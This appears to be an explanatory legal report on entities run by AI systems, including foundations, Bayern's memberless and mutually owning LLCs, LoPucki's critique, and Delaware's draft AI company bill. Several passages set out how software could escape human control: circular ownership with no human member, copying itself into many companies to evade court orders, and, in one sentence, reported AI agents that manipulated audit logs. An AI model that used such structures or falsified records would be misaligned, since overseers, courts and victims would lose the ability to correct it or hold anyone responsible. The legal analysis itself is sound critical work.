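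The same activities can qualify if the charter describes a public benefit and the foundation delivers it. Publishing research on how an autonomous system behaves is a scientific purpose, and having the AI maintain a free archive is an educational one. The AI's autonomy is then a means to these purposes, and the board would have to restrict it if it stopped serving them.

### Who makes the board keep to the purpose

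In the United States, state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing a charity's purpose. Donors and members of the public usually can't sue. Attorneys general have many charities to watch and few staff, so a small AI foundation might go years without anybody checking it. Swiss foundations are under permanent government oversight, and Bayern and colleagues write that the commercial register reviews a foundation's deed before registering it. A founder with an eccentric purpose would therefore probably hear any objections before transferring money.

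A Cayman foundation company relies on private parties to enforce its objects, and a careless founder may leave it with none. Under section 7(5) of the Cayman Islands act, the company has a duty to carry out its objects only if its memorandum says so and provides for people who can sue to enforce that duty. If the memorandum lacks those clauses, the directors could leave the AI switched off indefinitely without breaching any duty to pursue the objects. By default, the beneficiaries have no rights. The act also lets a director be the company's supervisor, so the founder could hold both roles.

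The licensed secretary is a partial check, because the company may not accept a gift until the secretary has confirmed that there appears to be no objection under the money-laundering rules. This would be awkward for a project like Truth Terminal, whose wallet received hundreds of tokens from strangers, since a public wallet can't refuse a transfer. The company could argue that receiving tokens is different from accepting them, but it would be wise to leave the tokens untouched until the secretary has cleared them. The maximum penalty for a breach is a $15,000 fine and five years in prison.

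Wyoming leaves oversight mostly to the members. The 2024 act mentions the attorney general only in its merger rules, which stop an association from diverting charitable property without the necessary order, although general charity law may still apply. Unless the governing principles provide otherwise, members owe the association no fiduciary duty and can sell their membership interests freely. They can also vote to dissolve the association, and by default they then share the remaining assets in proportion to their interests.

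This could be dangerous for an AI with a large treasury. Suppose a DUNA holds $10 million for an AI system while all its membership interests together sell for $4 million. A buyer could acquire a majority for a little over $2 million, vote to dissolve the association and collect more than $5 million. The DUNA's governing principles can prevent this by sending any remaining assets to a charity. The Wyoming Legislature's 2026 amendments also require a distribution to another nonprofit where federal law mandates one, which should protect a DUNA that has charitable tax status.

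### What US tax law adds

A tax-exempt private foundation must follow rules that Congress wrote in 1969. According to PolicyRisk, a reference site, Congress meant them to stop wealthy families from using foundations as tax shelters or to keep control of businesses. The rules apply whether a human or an AI agent makes the foundation's payments.

*Self-dealing.* A foundation may not do business with insiders, such as its founder, its managers, their families and companies they control. The insider pays an initial tax of 10% of the amount involved, and much more if they don't undo the deal. The tax usually applies even if the price was fair. If a US private foundation had made Truth Terminal's $1,000 payment to Ayrey, the payment would probably have been self-dealing. So would giving him the memecoin money the bot offered him. The foundation could still pay him a reasonable salary for work it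 needs.

Section 4944 of the tax code taxes investments that jeopardise a foundation's charitable purpose, as Bloomberg Tax's *Private Foundations* explains. The foundation pays 10% of the amount invested, and managers who knowingly took part can owe tax too. Treasury regulations exclude investments received as gifts, so a foundation wouldn't owe this tax merely for keeping donated Fartcoin. Selling the Fartcoin to buy GOAT, as Truth Terminal's project did, would be a new investment, and the board would have to show that it was prudent.

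The foundation must spend at least 5% of its average net assets on charitable purposes each year. Server bills count toward that 5% only if running the AI is itself a charitable activity.

Under section 4945, a foundation needs advance IRS approval of its procedures before it gives individuals grants for travel or study. If it makes a grant to an organisation that isn't a public charity, it generally has to investigate the recipient first and obtain reports afterwards. The foundation owes a 20% tax on any improper grant. Paying an illustrator for a drawing isn't a grant, but an AI agent that can send money to anyone may not reliably distinguish such payments from grants.

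There is also a 1.39% tax on net investment income for tax years beginning after 20 December 2019, according to the IRS's *Tax on net investment income*. Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, *Excise tax based on investment income*, is current through Public Law 119-99 and gives the same rate.

A foundation with average assets of $10 million that earned $600,000 in a year would have to pay out about $500,000, before small adjustments, and would owe $8,340 in tax on its income. That would leave $91,660 to add to its capital. If its assets earned nothing, the payout would shrink them by about 5% a year.

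Memecoins make the payout rule riskier. If a foundation's tokens have an average value of $40 million in one year, it must pay out about $2 million by the end of the next. If the tokens have lost 95% of their value by then, the payout will use up all of them. A board that accepts memecoins should probably sell enough early to cover the payout, even if the AI objects.

### Three ways to write the AI's role into the charter

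The safest charter makes the AI an adviser. The board asks for the AI's proposals and then decides for itself, which is lawful in all four forms. The board can ignore every proposal, but the charter can require the directors to consider each one and publish their reasons for rejecting it. An enforcer would then at least have a record of those reasons to review.

A charter can also let the board make the AI its delegate within a budget. The board of the $10 million foundation might top up a separate wallet to $5,000 each month for the AI to spend on servers, software and commissions. The board would prohibit grants, trading and payments to insiders, review the log monthly and keep the power to close the wallet. This gives the AI practical control over a small sum. The arrangement should be lawful in Delaware, the Cayman Islands and Wyoming. It is probably lawful in Switzerland too, but the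 board members may be personally liable for what the AI buys. Some people would accept that risk at $5,000 a month.

The most ambitious charter lets the AI propose plans that take effect unless the board vetoes them. This conflicts with the ordinary Delaware rules, under which a board acts by voting at a meeting or by the written consent of all its directors, so it can't approve a plan by staying silent. Directors can partly work around this under Section 141(f) of the Delaware Code by signing a consent that takes effect up to 60 days later, which they can revoke in the meantime. If the AI publishes a plan on 1 March, all the directors could sign it that day with effect from 15 March, and any one of them could stop it by revoking their consent before then. But human directors would still have to sign every plan, and a blanket signature for plans that the AI hasn't written yet would probably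 not count as a decision by the board.

A Delaware non-profit might be able to use section 141(j) to write a true veto rule into its charter, so that plans take effect unless the board objects. Wyoming's governing principles and a Cayman constitution also look flexible enough to allow one. In Switzerland, a board that lets plans take effect by silence risks giving up oversight it must keep. US grant rules are a problem for a veto rule wherever they apply, because they require someone to actively investigate recipients.

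Of the three models, the delegate with a budget gives an AI system the most control that existing law fairly clearly supports. A founder could combine it with the adviser's role for larger sums. The veto model might work for routine spending in jurisdictions with more flexible laws, but it depends on directors reading the plans, and only a court case would settle whether it is valid.

### A holding company instead of a foundation

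Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, proposes a different host, made up of two companies, in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026). He argues that nobody can currently tell whether advanced AI systems are conscious, and that wrongly denying them moral relevance could do severe and irreversible harm. Wrongly granting it would have downsides too, but he considers them more limited. He concludes that institutions should start giving AI systems a limited, reversible legal role before the question of consciousness is settled.

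In his design, an AI system runs the day-to-day business of an operating company in Cyprus or Malta. The operating company makes the contracts and owns the assets. A holding company owns the operating company and acts as its director, which both countries allow. A human with fiduciary duties controls the holding company and can veto decisions and shut the AI system down. The AI has no legal personality, despite the article's subtitle, *Legal Personhood as Functional Instrument*.

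The operating company's articles would commit half its net profits to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for recognising artificial entities. The company would keep the rest. A charity would have difficulty with some of this advocacy, but a company needs no charitable purpose. The company would also publish quarterly reports, keep tamper-resistant logs of important decisions and have an outside audit every year. Crimes, security breaches or systematic departures from the company's purpose would immediately suspend the AI's autonomy. Repeated complaints or too little revenue would lead to a review. If the company dissolved, the holding company would take direct control and distribute the remaining assets according to that purpose.

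The design deals well with the human-director rule and with delegation, because an identifiable human stays in charge. It protects the purpose less well. Changes to the purpose are supposed to require public justification, consultation and external review, but Brensing relies largely on reputational damage to deter the holding company from taking the money. A company's sole owner can ordinarily change its articles, and no attorney general or foundation supervisor oversees the company. Replacing the holding company with a foundation that has an independent enforcer would give somebody the right to object.

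Liability is also weaker than the article suggests. Brensing says the holding company bears ultimate legal liability, but a parent company ordinarily doesn't pay its subsidiary's debts. He answers that courts can "pierce the corporate veil", making owners pay when they have used a company to evade their obligations. Courts rarely do this, and anyone the AI harmed would first have to prove the abuse. A written guarantee from the holding company, or insurance, would be much more dependable.

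The precautionary argument does not clearly support this structure either. If a conscious system might suffer, letting it manage a company doesn't obviously help, especially when a human can still switch it off. The company would have its own legal interests, including in its survival, but those could differ from whatever interests the AI has. The argument that the structure makes responsibility clearer is stronger, since a customer would at least know which company to sue. Brensing says that a pilot in Cyprus is still under development, so nobody has yet seen how the veto, the audits or the shutdown procedure would work in practice.

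## Can an AI system run a company under existing law?

In most foundations, a human board can overrule the AI system, but an American LLC doesn't need a board. Its members, who own it, set its internal rules in a private contract called the operating agreement, and state law puts few limits on those rules. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that a founder can use this freedom to put software in charge of an LLC and then leave. The software would still not be a legal person, but it would make decisions for the LLC, which is one, and nobody inside the company could overrule it.

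Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, noted that a program can take payments in bitcoin without a bank account in anybody's name. He imagined a program that runs a network of vending machines and pays people in bitcoin to refill them. Such a program can trade without a company, but it can't own the machines or sue a supplier, whereas an LLC can do both. Bayern developed the idea in several articles and a book, *Autonomous Organizations* (2021).

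### A company with no members

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program's hardware and any intellectual property in it to the company.
4. The founder withdraws.

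The company still owns its property and has to follow its operating agreement, but it has no owner. The program doesn't have to be intelligent, because the agreement can refer to any output that a court could verify. Bayern thinks a simple escrow program would be enough. The company needs some way to respond to lawsuits, since a court can rule against a defendant who never appears. The founder could hire a lawyer in advance and give that lawyer power only to defend the company.

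The obstacle is in step 4. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The 90-day period allows for ordinary gaps in ownership, as in Bayern's example of a family company in which the last parent dies and the children have 30 days to decide whether to join.

Bayern answers that the founder can use the operating agreement to override the 90-day rule, because the act doesn't list it among the rules that an operating agreement can't change. He acknowledged in 2014 that the omission might be an oversight. Some state statutes are at least as flexible. Bayern and colleagues point out that New York allows an LLC 180 days without members, or any other period its operating agreement sets. Virginia lets an LLC start without members and sets no default deadline for finding one.

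Bayern also notes that a dissolved company continues to exist while it winds up, which means collecting what it is owed, selling its property and paying its creditors. This can take years, and people who aren't members can do it, so he thinks software could run the company in the meantime. This fallback seems weak, because a company that is winding up is supposed to be finishing its business and may not be free to make new contracts.

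### Two companies that own each other

A founder can avoid the 90-day rule by using a method that Bayern first described in 2015. The founder forms two LLCs, starting as the only member of each, and gives both an operating agreement that defers to the same program. The founder then has each company admit the other as a member, and withdraws from both. Each company is now the other's only member, so neither is memberless.

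The table shows who controls company A at each stage, under the uniform act's default rule that every member must consent to amending the agreement or voluntarily dissolving the company. The table also applies to company B if the two companies' names are swapped.

| Stage | Who can amend A's agreement? | Who can sue in A's name? | Who can dissolve A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder has formed A and B | The founder | The founder | The founder |
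| Both agreements defer to the program | The founder | The program, through a lawyer, unless the founder changes the agreement | The founder |
| A and B have admitted each other | The founder and B together | The program, through a lawyer | The founder and B together, or a court if either asks |
| The founder has left | B, as the program decides | The program, through a lawyer | B, as the program decides, or a court if B asks |

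The state can also dissolve either company at any stage, for example if it doesn't pay its fees. Outsiders can sue A and collect from its assets, but they can't change its agreement.

The founder gives up sole control at the third stage, before leaving. From then on, any change to A needs B's consent, and B does what the program decides. A founder who then finds a bug can fix it only if the program agrees or the founder still has the server password.

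Corporate law has long restricted arrangements in which companies own each other. In a traditional American corporation, a subsidiary can't vote its parent's shares, because the parent's directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. Bayern says that LLC statutes typically contain no such rule. His main opponent, LoPucki (2018), finds the memberless LLC questionable in *Algorithmic Entities* but agrees that two companies which are each other's only members satisfy the statutes.

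Human members can also stay in the company without having any power. Bayern imagines an LLC that pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members. Its agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change, so 11 refusals would block one, and the founder could pay 20 members in advance to vote no. Four friends who like the project could get much the same result by requiring unanimity and promising each other not to interfere.

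### Would a court accept it?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in a series of posts and a 2019 article that courts would reject the memberless LLC. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so in his view a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute lets an LLC continue for a time without members. If the definition allows a gap of 180 days, a court can't use it to decide how long a gap may last.

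Bayern has the stronger textual argument in this exchange, but a legislature that allows a gap between owners hasn't necessarily agreed to a company that will never have an owner again. He also relies on "shelf" LLCs, which lawyers form without members and keep until a client needs one, though he concedes that these differ from a company that software runs permanently.

Scherer objects more broadly that the result is absurd and that judges don't read statutes to reach absurd results. Bayern answers with an example in which a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company and sue. Bayern asks what a court would gain by undoing the purchase, and what legal wrong the neighbours have suffered. By the time anyone objects, such a company might have made millions of transactions with people who did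 nothing wrong.

This case is easy because nobody has been hurt. Suppose instead that the company spends all its money and its delivery drones then injure someone. The victim would want to recover damages from the founder, and a judge could rule that the founder never validly withdrew without undoing any innocent person's purchase. The LLC probably wouldn't protect the founder in any case. Bayern wrote in 2014 that an LLC shields its members from the company's liabilities but not from liability for their own negligence, such as releasing a dangerous program.

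In his 2019 essay, Bayern cites no court decision on a memberless company run by software and discusses such a case as something still to come. In 2017, Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over the British versions. Aineko LLC, which the AI agent Manfred reportedly formed in Ohio, presumably has a human member, so it wouldn't currently test the theory.

### Does the structure just hide a human?

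A founder who withdraws on paper might keep a copy of the private key. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would have trouble finding out. Bayern lists this secrecy among the reasons courts couldn't stop the technique, since organisers could name a false member or rewrite the agreement when somebody sues. But the same secrecy would also prevent a court from confirming that a company supposedly run by software has no humans in it.

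Even an honest founder's software needs maintenance, and Bayern and colleagues warn that the programmer who provides it may become the only person with any influence over the company. Company law has few or no rules for programmers, so a contractor with the administrator's password may have none of the rights and duties that a court could identify for a member of an ordinary LLC.

The founder could make the program impossible to change, but the company would then be stuck with its original instructions when circumstances change, as Bayern and colleagues also point out. They compare this to blockchain organisations whose built-in commands turned out to be unwise. Anyone who can repair the software has practical control of the company, but if nobody can repair it, mistakes are permanent. If the program relies on a language model rented from another company, that provider can also stop it by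 closing the account.

### The argument in Britain, Germany and Switzerland

Bayern and colleagues found no company form in these three countries as flexible as the American LLC. One reason is that ordinary companies in all three must have a human director.

A British limited liability partnership (LLP) avoids that rule because it has no board. It needs two members, but both can be companies, and they don't have to publish their agreement or even write it down. They could agree that the LLP will follow a program's decisions, and then take no part in its daily business. They would still have to approve the accounts, and if they are British companies, each needs a human director.

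In theory, both members could then withdraw at the same moment. British law makes a member personally liable for knowingly carrying on an LLP with fewer than two members for more than six months, but here no member would be left. The LLP would not dissolve automatically, but Bayern and colleagues doubt that it would last. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off because nobody would be there to sign the accounts.

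German lawyers have debated the memberless company since 1915. A GmbH, the German equivalent of an LLC, can lose its only member by accident, for instance when that member dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. Most German scholars think the company can then continue only for a transitional period before it dissolves, partly because a company without members has nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues suggest that software could make those decisions, though the law would still require a human director.

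They also say the member of a GmbH must be human, which would rule out the two-company method. LoPucki says a company can be a member and German law doesn't prohibit two GmbHs from owning each other. He is right about membership, since German corporate groups routinely own GmbHs through other companies. He also considers the human director less of an obstacle than it looks, because the owners can dismiss a director who disobeys the program.

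Swiss law is stricter. A company can't own all of its own shares, because nobody could then vote at the shareholders' meeting. Circular ownership through a subsidiary is ruled out for the same reason. The remaining option is a foundation, which has a human board.

LoPucki compared eight jurisdictions outside the United States and ranked the Cayman Islands LLC as the most favorable to software. A Cayman LLC must always have a member, but that member can be another company. Circular ownership is legal, and no human has to take part in management. The two-company method should therefore work there too.

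A founder could also form the company in the United States and do business in Europe. Bayern and colleagues think it is unclear how far European countries would tolerate this, but LoPucki thinks a treaty between Germany and the United States probably entitles a Delaware company to operate in Germany.

### Why LoPucki thinks such companies would suit criminals

LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, agrees with Bayern about most of the law but thinks the result is dangerous. He calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if a program makes all its decisions and the program's creator can no longer modify it. His article mainly responds to Bayern's earlier argument that such a company adds little risk, because a program can already do nearly everything a company can if one willing human helps it.

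He first explains what a program gains from having a company. A program that encrypts people's files can collect a ransom in bitcoin without a company. To spend the money on anything but other criminals' services, it needs an identity that can rent an office, open a bank account and enforce a contract. It could pretend to be a human, but that takes fraud, and eventually somebody will expect to meet the human. A company would give it a legal identity, and a company can send a different employee to each meeting without looking suspicious.

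He then gives three reasons why a company without humans is worse than one with a human accomplice:

- The program may pursue its goal where even a hardened criminal would stop. LoPucki assumes that it will lack sympathy unless somebody builds sympathy in.
- Nobody can threaten it with prison or shame it in front of its friends.
- It can copy itself into new companies. LoPucki found that registering an LLC cost $50 in Arizona, and that Delaware would complete an incorporation within an hour for $1,000. A court that seizes one company's money doesn't stop the others.

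He concludes that these companies will prosper "first and most" in crime and terrorism, where having no body to arrest helps most. The strongest part of this prediction from incentives is the point about copying, since it holds whatever the program's character. The point about deterrence is true but incomplete. A court can't frighten software, but it can freeze a bank account or order a hosting company to shut down a server, and a program that needs legitimate banks and landlords is exposed to such orders.

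LoPucki also asks who would launch a company they can't control. Some people might do it out of curiosity, as some writers of computer viruses did. A donor might trust software more than a charity's future managers. Others might want to fund terrorism, or to receive the profits without the blame. If a founder tells a program only to maximise returns and it later commits a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended the crime. This is consistent with Bayern's view that a careless founder can be sued, because a negligence claim doesn't require proof of intent.

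Cost was still a barrier in 2018, when LoPucki estimated that a computer able to run IBM's Watson would cost $500,000 to $1 million. Watson was his example of software that might manage a complex business. Developers can now rent far more capable models and pay by use.

### Why a ban would be hard to enforce

A legislature could end the two-company method by requiring every LLC to have a human member, directly or through a chain of owners. Bayern accepts that legislatures could repeal the rules he relies on. But he points out that the method needs only one willing state, because American courts decide questions about a company's internal management under the law of the state where it registered. A company that registers in a permissive state can do business in the others.

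LoPucki's case against the present system centres on competition for company registrations. States and small countries earn money by registering companies, and they attract registrations by asking few questions. Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue from registrations in the mid-2000s. A state that banned companies run by software would lose some registrations, while the companies would lose very little. A company can move by forming a new company elsewhere, transferring its assets to the new one and dissolving, all without moving its servers or warehouses.

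He tested how much freedom Delaware allows by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose charter gives management to an LLC instead of a board of directors. Delaware accepted the filing. He takes this as evidence that even a corporation can do without human directors, although state law requires directors to be human. This is weak evidence, because a filing office doesn't decide whether every clause in a charter is valid.

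LoPucki also imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning such companies. He says that a program that registers a company in all ten can be expected to survive in one. That is the average outcome, but the chance that at least one jurisdiction permits the company is only about 65% if the ten decisions are independent. They probably wouldn't be, since a serious crime by one of these companies could lead many legislatures to act at once.

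A state can also bar foreign companies from doing business within its borders or seize their property there. LoPucki acknowledges these powers but says governments rarely use them to police how foreign companies run themselves. Governments would first have to know which companies to exclude, but when he wrote, most American states didn't ask who owned or controlled a company. A federal bill to require companies to identify the humans who control them had been pending for nine years, and he reported that it had little chance of passing.

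Congress did pass such a law in 2021, the Corporate Transparency Act, so LoPucki was too pessimistic on that point. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting, which removed most of the law's value for finding a domestic company that software controls. LoPucki's remedy is for governments to stop competing for registrations, which he considers unlikely.

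Bayern's 2019 essay quotes LoPucki's warning that the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises, but it doesn't really answer him and leaves the benefits and dangers for another time. Some of Bayern's reply to Scherer also applies to LoPucki, however. Bayern points out that people already abuse ordinary LLCs, for example to hide who owns expensive property, yet nobody concludes that LLCs are absurd. He thinks the law should respond to the harm a company does, whoever or whatever runs it, and he notes that the state can still regulate, sue or dissolve a company without members.

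This works for harms that a court can compensate or stop in time. It works less well against a program that has copied itself into a hundred companies, because the state would have to find and dissolve each one. Bayern's claim that nobody could prevent these companies anyway doesn't resolve this problem, since LoPucki is alarmed for the same reason.

### What Wyoming's DAO statute allows

Some states have since added provisions for software to their company statutes. Vermont's 2018 law lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology", as Bayern notes. Wyoming added a supplement for DAOs to its LLC act in 2021 and later created a separate non-profit form for them, the DUNA. A 2026 Delaware draft bill would go further and create a type of company for an AI agent to manage.

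Wyoming's supplement originally let founders declare their company "algorithmically managed", which gave management to the company's smart contracts instead of its members. The legislature amended the supplement in 2022, and the new version appears to drop this label and give management to the members, or to the members together with the smart contracts.

Even the 2021 version kept people involved. Somebody had to file the articles and keep a registered agent in Wyoming to receive legal papers. The company could register as algorithmically managed only if its smart contracts could be updated. It dissolved if it went a year without taking any action or approving a proposal. The ordinary LLC act applied to whatever the supplement didn't cover, including most questions about members.

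The statute was also written for simpler software than an AI agent. A smart contract carries out fixed rules on a blockchain, where anyone can inspect them, while a language model runs on an ordinary server and may answer the same question differently on different days. As in a DUNA, a founder could connect the two with a smart contract that pays whenever the model's key signs. The statute would then recognise the contract, but whoever runs the server could still change the model that triggers the payments.

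## What new kinds of company run by AI have legislators proposed?

A draft bill in Delaware, dated 2 June 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with one owner and an AI agent as manager. A company-law bill in Argentina would create an "automated company" that operates through algorithms or AI agents. The Delaware bill was still a draft on 30 November 2026, and the Argentine one was still a bill in August 2026.

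A business can already let an AI agent run its daily affairs. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the employees. The shop opened in April 2026 as an experiment and needed no special statute. An AIC would mainly limit what the people behind such an agent owe if it causes harm.

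### One member and an AI manager

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, was the principal drafter of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), according to Spotlight Delaware. The bill does not yet name a sponsor. One of its two chapters defines the company, and the other sets up a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which approved businesses are exempt from some rules for a limited time. AICs would exist only as part of the trial.

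The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision". The company's owner, called the member, designates an AI agent as the manager. The AI then also becomes the company's agent in the legal sense, so it can bind the company to contracts. The AI doesn't become a legal person. The draft counts it as a "person" only where that word refers to the manager, and the company owns the property and owes the debts.

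An AIC has exactly one member. Under the company chapter, the member can be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. Under the sandbox chapter, the successful applicant becomes the member, and only an entity organised in Delaware can apply. The definition of "entity" excludes individuals, so during the trial an individual who wants an AIC would have to form an LLC first.

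An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, and an AIC that loses its member dissolves. These rules prevent an AIC from being a memberless company like Bayern's, but the draft doesn't require the LLC that owns an AIC to have a human owner. The AIC must give its registered agent in Delaware the name of an individual who represents the member. That individual can be sued in Delaware but has no stated duty to supervise the software.

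The company's public certificate of formation must contain a reasonably detailed statement of purpose, and the company has no power to act outside that purpose. The operating agreement can't vary the purpose, but the member who owns the company can amend the certificate at any time, so the purpose limits the AI manager much more than it limits the owner.

The operating agreement must also summarise the AI agent's structure, abilities and training. The member can change any of these without amending the agreement, as long as the summary stays accurate. For example, if the summary describes the agent only as "a large language model with payment tools", the member could retrain it many times without an amendment.

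Under the draft, the company owns the assets, and only the member can sue in the company's name to enforce its rights. Either the agent or the member can decide to pay profits to the member, and the member can dissolve the company at any time. Some descriptions of the proposal overstate the agent's powers. For example, WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that the agent could own assets and file lawsuits.

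Under the draft, the member owes the company duties of loyalty and care, but no such duties are stated for the AI manager. In an ordinary company, the managers owe fiduciary duties. Only the member can bring the company's claims, so a member that breached its duties would have to sue itself. A court-appointed receiver winding up the company could perhaps bring the claim instead.

### Signed records, knowledge and intent

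The manager must document "any action" it takes in a signed record. Software can't sign anything in its own right under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, but Delaware's draft avoids this problem by treating the manager as a person for the purpose of signing. A signature still requires a "present intent to authenticate", and courts have never had to decide whether software has such an intent.

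The draft doesn't define an action. An AI agent that buys server time might search for prices, fill in a form, correct an error and then pay, which could count as one action or four. The sandbox chapter defines a record more broadly, to cover everything the agent receives as input or creates as output. The member must keep the test records for at least two years after leaving the trial.

The sandbox's administrator can demand the records, but nobody has to review them routinely. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that an attorney would review the logs, based on an interview with Krista Griffith, a state representative who helped oversee the drafting. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fasken, adds that each AI would have limits encoded in it and would check its plans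 against them before acting. Neither safeguard is in the text of 2 June. They may come from a later version, or from plans for rules that the sandbox's committee would adopt.

Fasken also raises a more basic problem, that the agent writes the evidence others would use to judge it. Recent incident reports describe AI agents that manipulated records and audit logs. A bank statement or a hosting provider's log would be a better check on an agent than its own signed records, but the draft doesn't require anyone to compare them.

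Two presumptions address the many legal claims that depend on what somebody knew or intended. The first is that the AI agent and the company know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. The second is that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent individual could reasonably have foreseen.

Suppose an AIC sells a used machine to another business. The agent has the maintenance file, which records a cracked part, but it tells the buyer that the machine is sound. A buyer suing for fraud would normally have to prove that the seller knew about the crack. Here the court would presume that the company knew, and the company would probably have to show otherwise.

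The words "can derive" could cover much more than this. Given enough time, a capable language model can work out many facts, including ones it never considered during the sale. Read literally, the presumption would make the company responsible for knowing all of them. A court would probably look for a narrower reading, and Fasken considers it unclear how the presumptions would work in practice.

The presumption about consequences has the opposite weakness, because it depends on what a prudent human could foresee, and AI agents sometimes fail in ways that no human would expect. Someone injured by such a failure would have to prove intent without the presumption, or rely on a claim such as negligence that doesn't require intent.

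Neither presumption applies to the member. A court could find that the company knew about the cracked part without finding that its owner did.

### What the member has to pay

Like the member of an LLC, the member of an AIC doesn't owe the company's debts merely because it is the member. The draft also provides that if the company was "adequately capitalized" when the harmful act took place, a court can't hold the member liable under the law of agency or solely because the company was the member's instrument. In that case, an injured party couldn't argue that the AI was the owner's tool and that its acts were the owner's.

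Even with enough capital in the company, the member is liable in two situations:

- The member used the company for fraud or a "willful violation of law".
- The member caused or allowed the company to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose.

The first exception is broader than the word "wilful" suggests. The draft defines a violation as wilful if the violator "knew or should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, so carelessness about the law could be enough. What counts as "using" the company for a violation is less clear. If an AI agent decides by itself to fix prices with a competitor, the member could plausibly argue that it didn't use the company for anything.

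Inadequate capital removes the second protection, so a claimant can again argue that the company was the owner's instrument. Supporters and reporters often summarise the draft as automatically making the member pay every debt, but the claimant would still have to win that argument.

As with an LLC, the draft's shield also doesn't protect a member from liability that other law imposes for the member's own conduct. A victim could sue the member for choosing an unsuitable model or ignoring warnings about it. The shield does block the easier claim, in which the victim only has to show that the AI acted for its owner.

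### The capital test

An AIC is adequately capitalised on a given day if it meets five conditions. It must be able to continue as a going concern, have enough capital for its line of business, and be able to pay its debts when they are due. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or cash equivalents, such as government securities that mature within three months of purchase. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

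For the last two conditions, liabilities include contingent ones, which the company will owe only if something happens, such as losing a lawsuit. The table uses an invented minimum of $250,000 and a hypothetical company with assets of $900,000, liabilities of $500,000 and cash of $300,000. It shows the company's position before and after somebody brings a contingent claim for $200,000.

| | Before the claim | After the claim |
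|---|---|---|
| Liabilities, including contingent ones | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| Minimum capital amount | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Total that assets must exceed | $750,000 | $950,000 |
| Assets | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Asset condition | Passes by $150,000 | Falls $50,000 short |
| Cash condition | Passes by $50,000 | Passes by $50,000 |

After the claim, the member must contribute more than $50,000, because assets must exceed the total. A creditor can enforce this duty on the company's behalf.

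The calculation counts the claim at its full $200,000. The draft doesn't specify how to value a contingent liability, and a company would probably argue for multiplying the claim by the chance of losing, which its lawyers could underestimate. If that chance is 50%, the claim counts as $100,000 and the company still passes. It would fail once the chance reached 75%, because the claim would then use up the whole $150,000 margin.

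The same test limits how much the owner can take out. Before the claim, the company could pay the owner at most $50,000, because a larger payment would bring its cash below the minimum.

Memecoins would count toward a company's total assets, at whatever value it can justify in its accounts, but not as cash or short-term securities. Even stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady price against a currency, don't clearly fit the draft's definition of cash. In April 2026, the investor Mark Cuban suggested that a state let anyone form a company with an AI agent and stablecoins. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox project, according to Spotlight Delaware.

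The duty to add capital could undermine the liability shield. Suppose the same company faces a $5 million court judgment for an accident it caused, instead of the $200,000 claim. Its liabilities and the minimum then add up to $5.75 million, so to keep the company adequately capitalised, the member would have to contribute more than $4.85 million, which would cover nearly all of the harm.

That result conflicts with the liability shield, under which the member isn't liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A member would argue that it can dissolve the company and stop contributing. The victim would reply that the duty to contribute had already arisen and that creditors can enforce it. Courts would probably favour the shield, since Zeberkiewicz described it to Spotlight Delaware as the incentive for joining the trial. But the drafters should settle the point in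 the text, because the difference to an injured person could be millions of dollars.

### How an AIC ends

The member can dissolve an AIC at will, and the operating agreement can name other events that dissolve it. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialised business court, to dissolve it for cause, such as inadequate capital, unlawful activity, business outside the stated purpose or 30 days without an AI agent. The court can choose a milder remedy. If the company loses its agent, for example because a provider withdraws the model, the member has to run the business until it designates a new agent, which it must do within 30 days.

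The dissolved company then pays its debts and gives anything left to the member. It can give known claimants a deadline of at least 120 days to submit their claims. For other claimants, it can publish a newspaper notice that bars their claims unless they sue within three years. After dissolution, the member has to return money for such claims only up to the amount it received.

### The committee and the 24-month test

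A committee with ten voting members would decide who joins the trial. Four would serve because of the offices they hold: the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court and the chair of the state's AI Commission. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with AI experience, and the Secretary of State would appoint two more members. Four legislators would attend without a vote.

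Delaware's governor also appoints the Secretary of State, so seven of the committee's ten votes depend directly or indirectly on the governor, and six are enough for the committee to act. The Chief Justice's seat is also awkward, because the Chief Justice's court hears appeals from the Court of Chancery, which handles disputes over an AIC's transactions.

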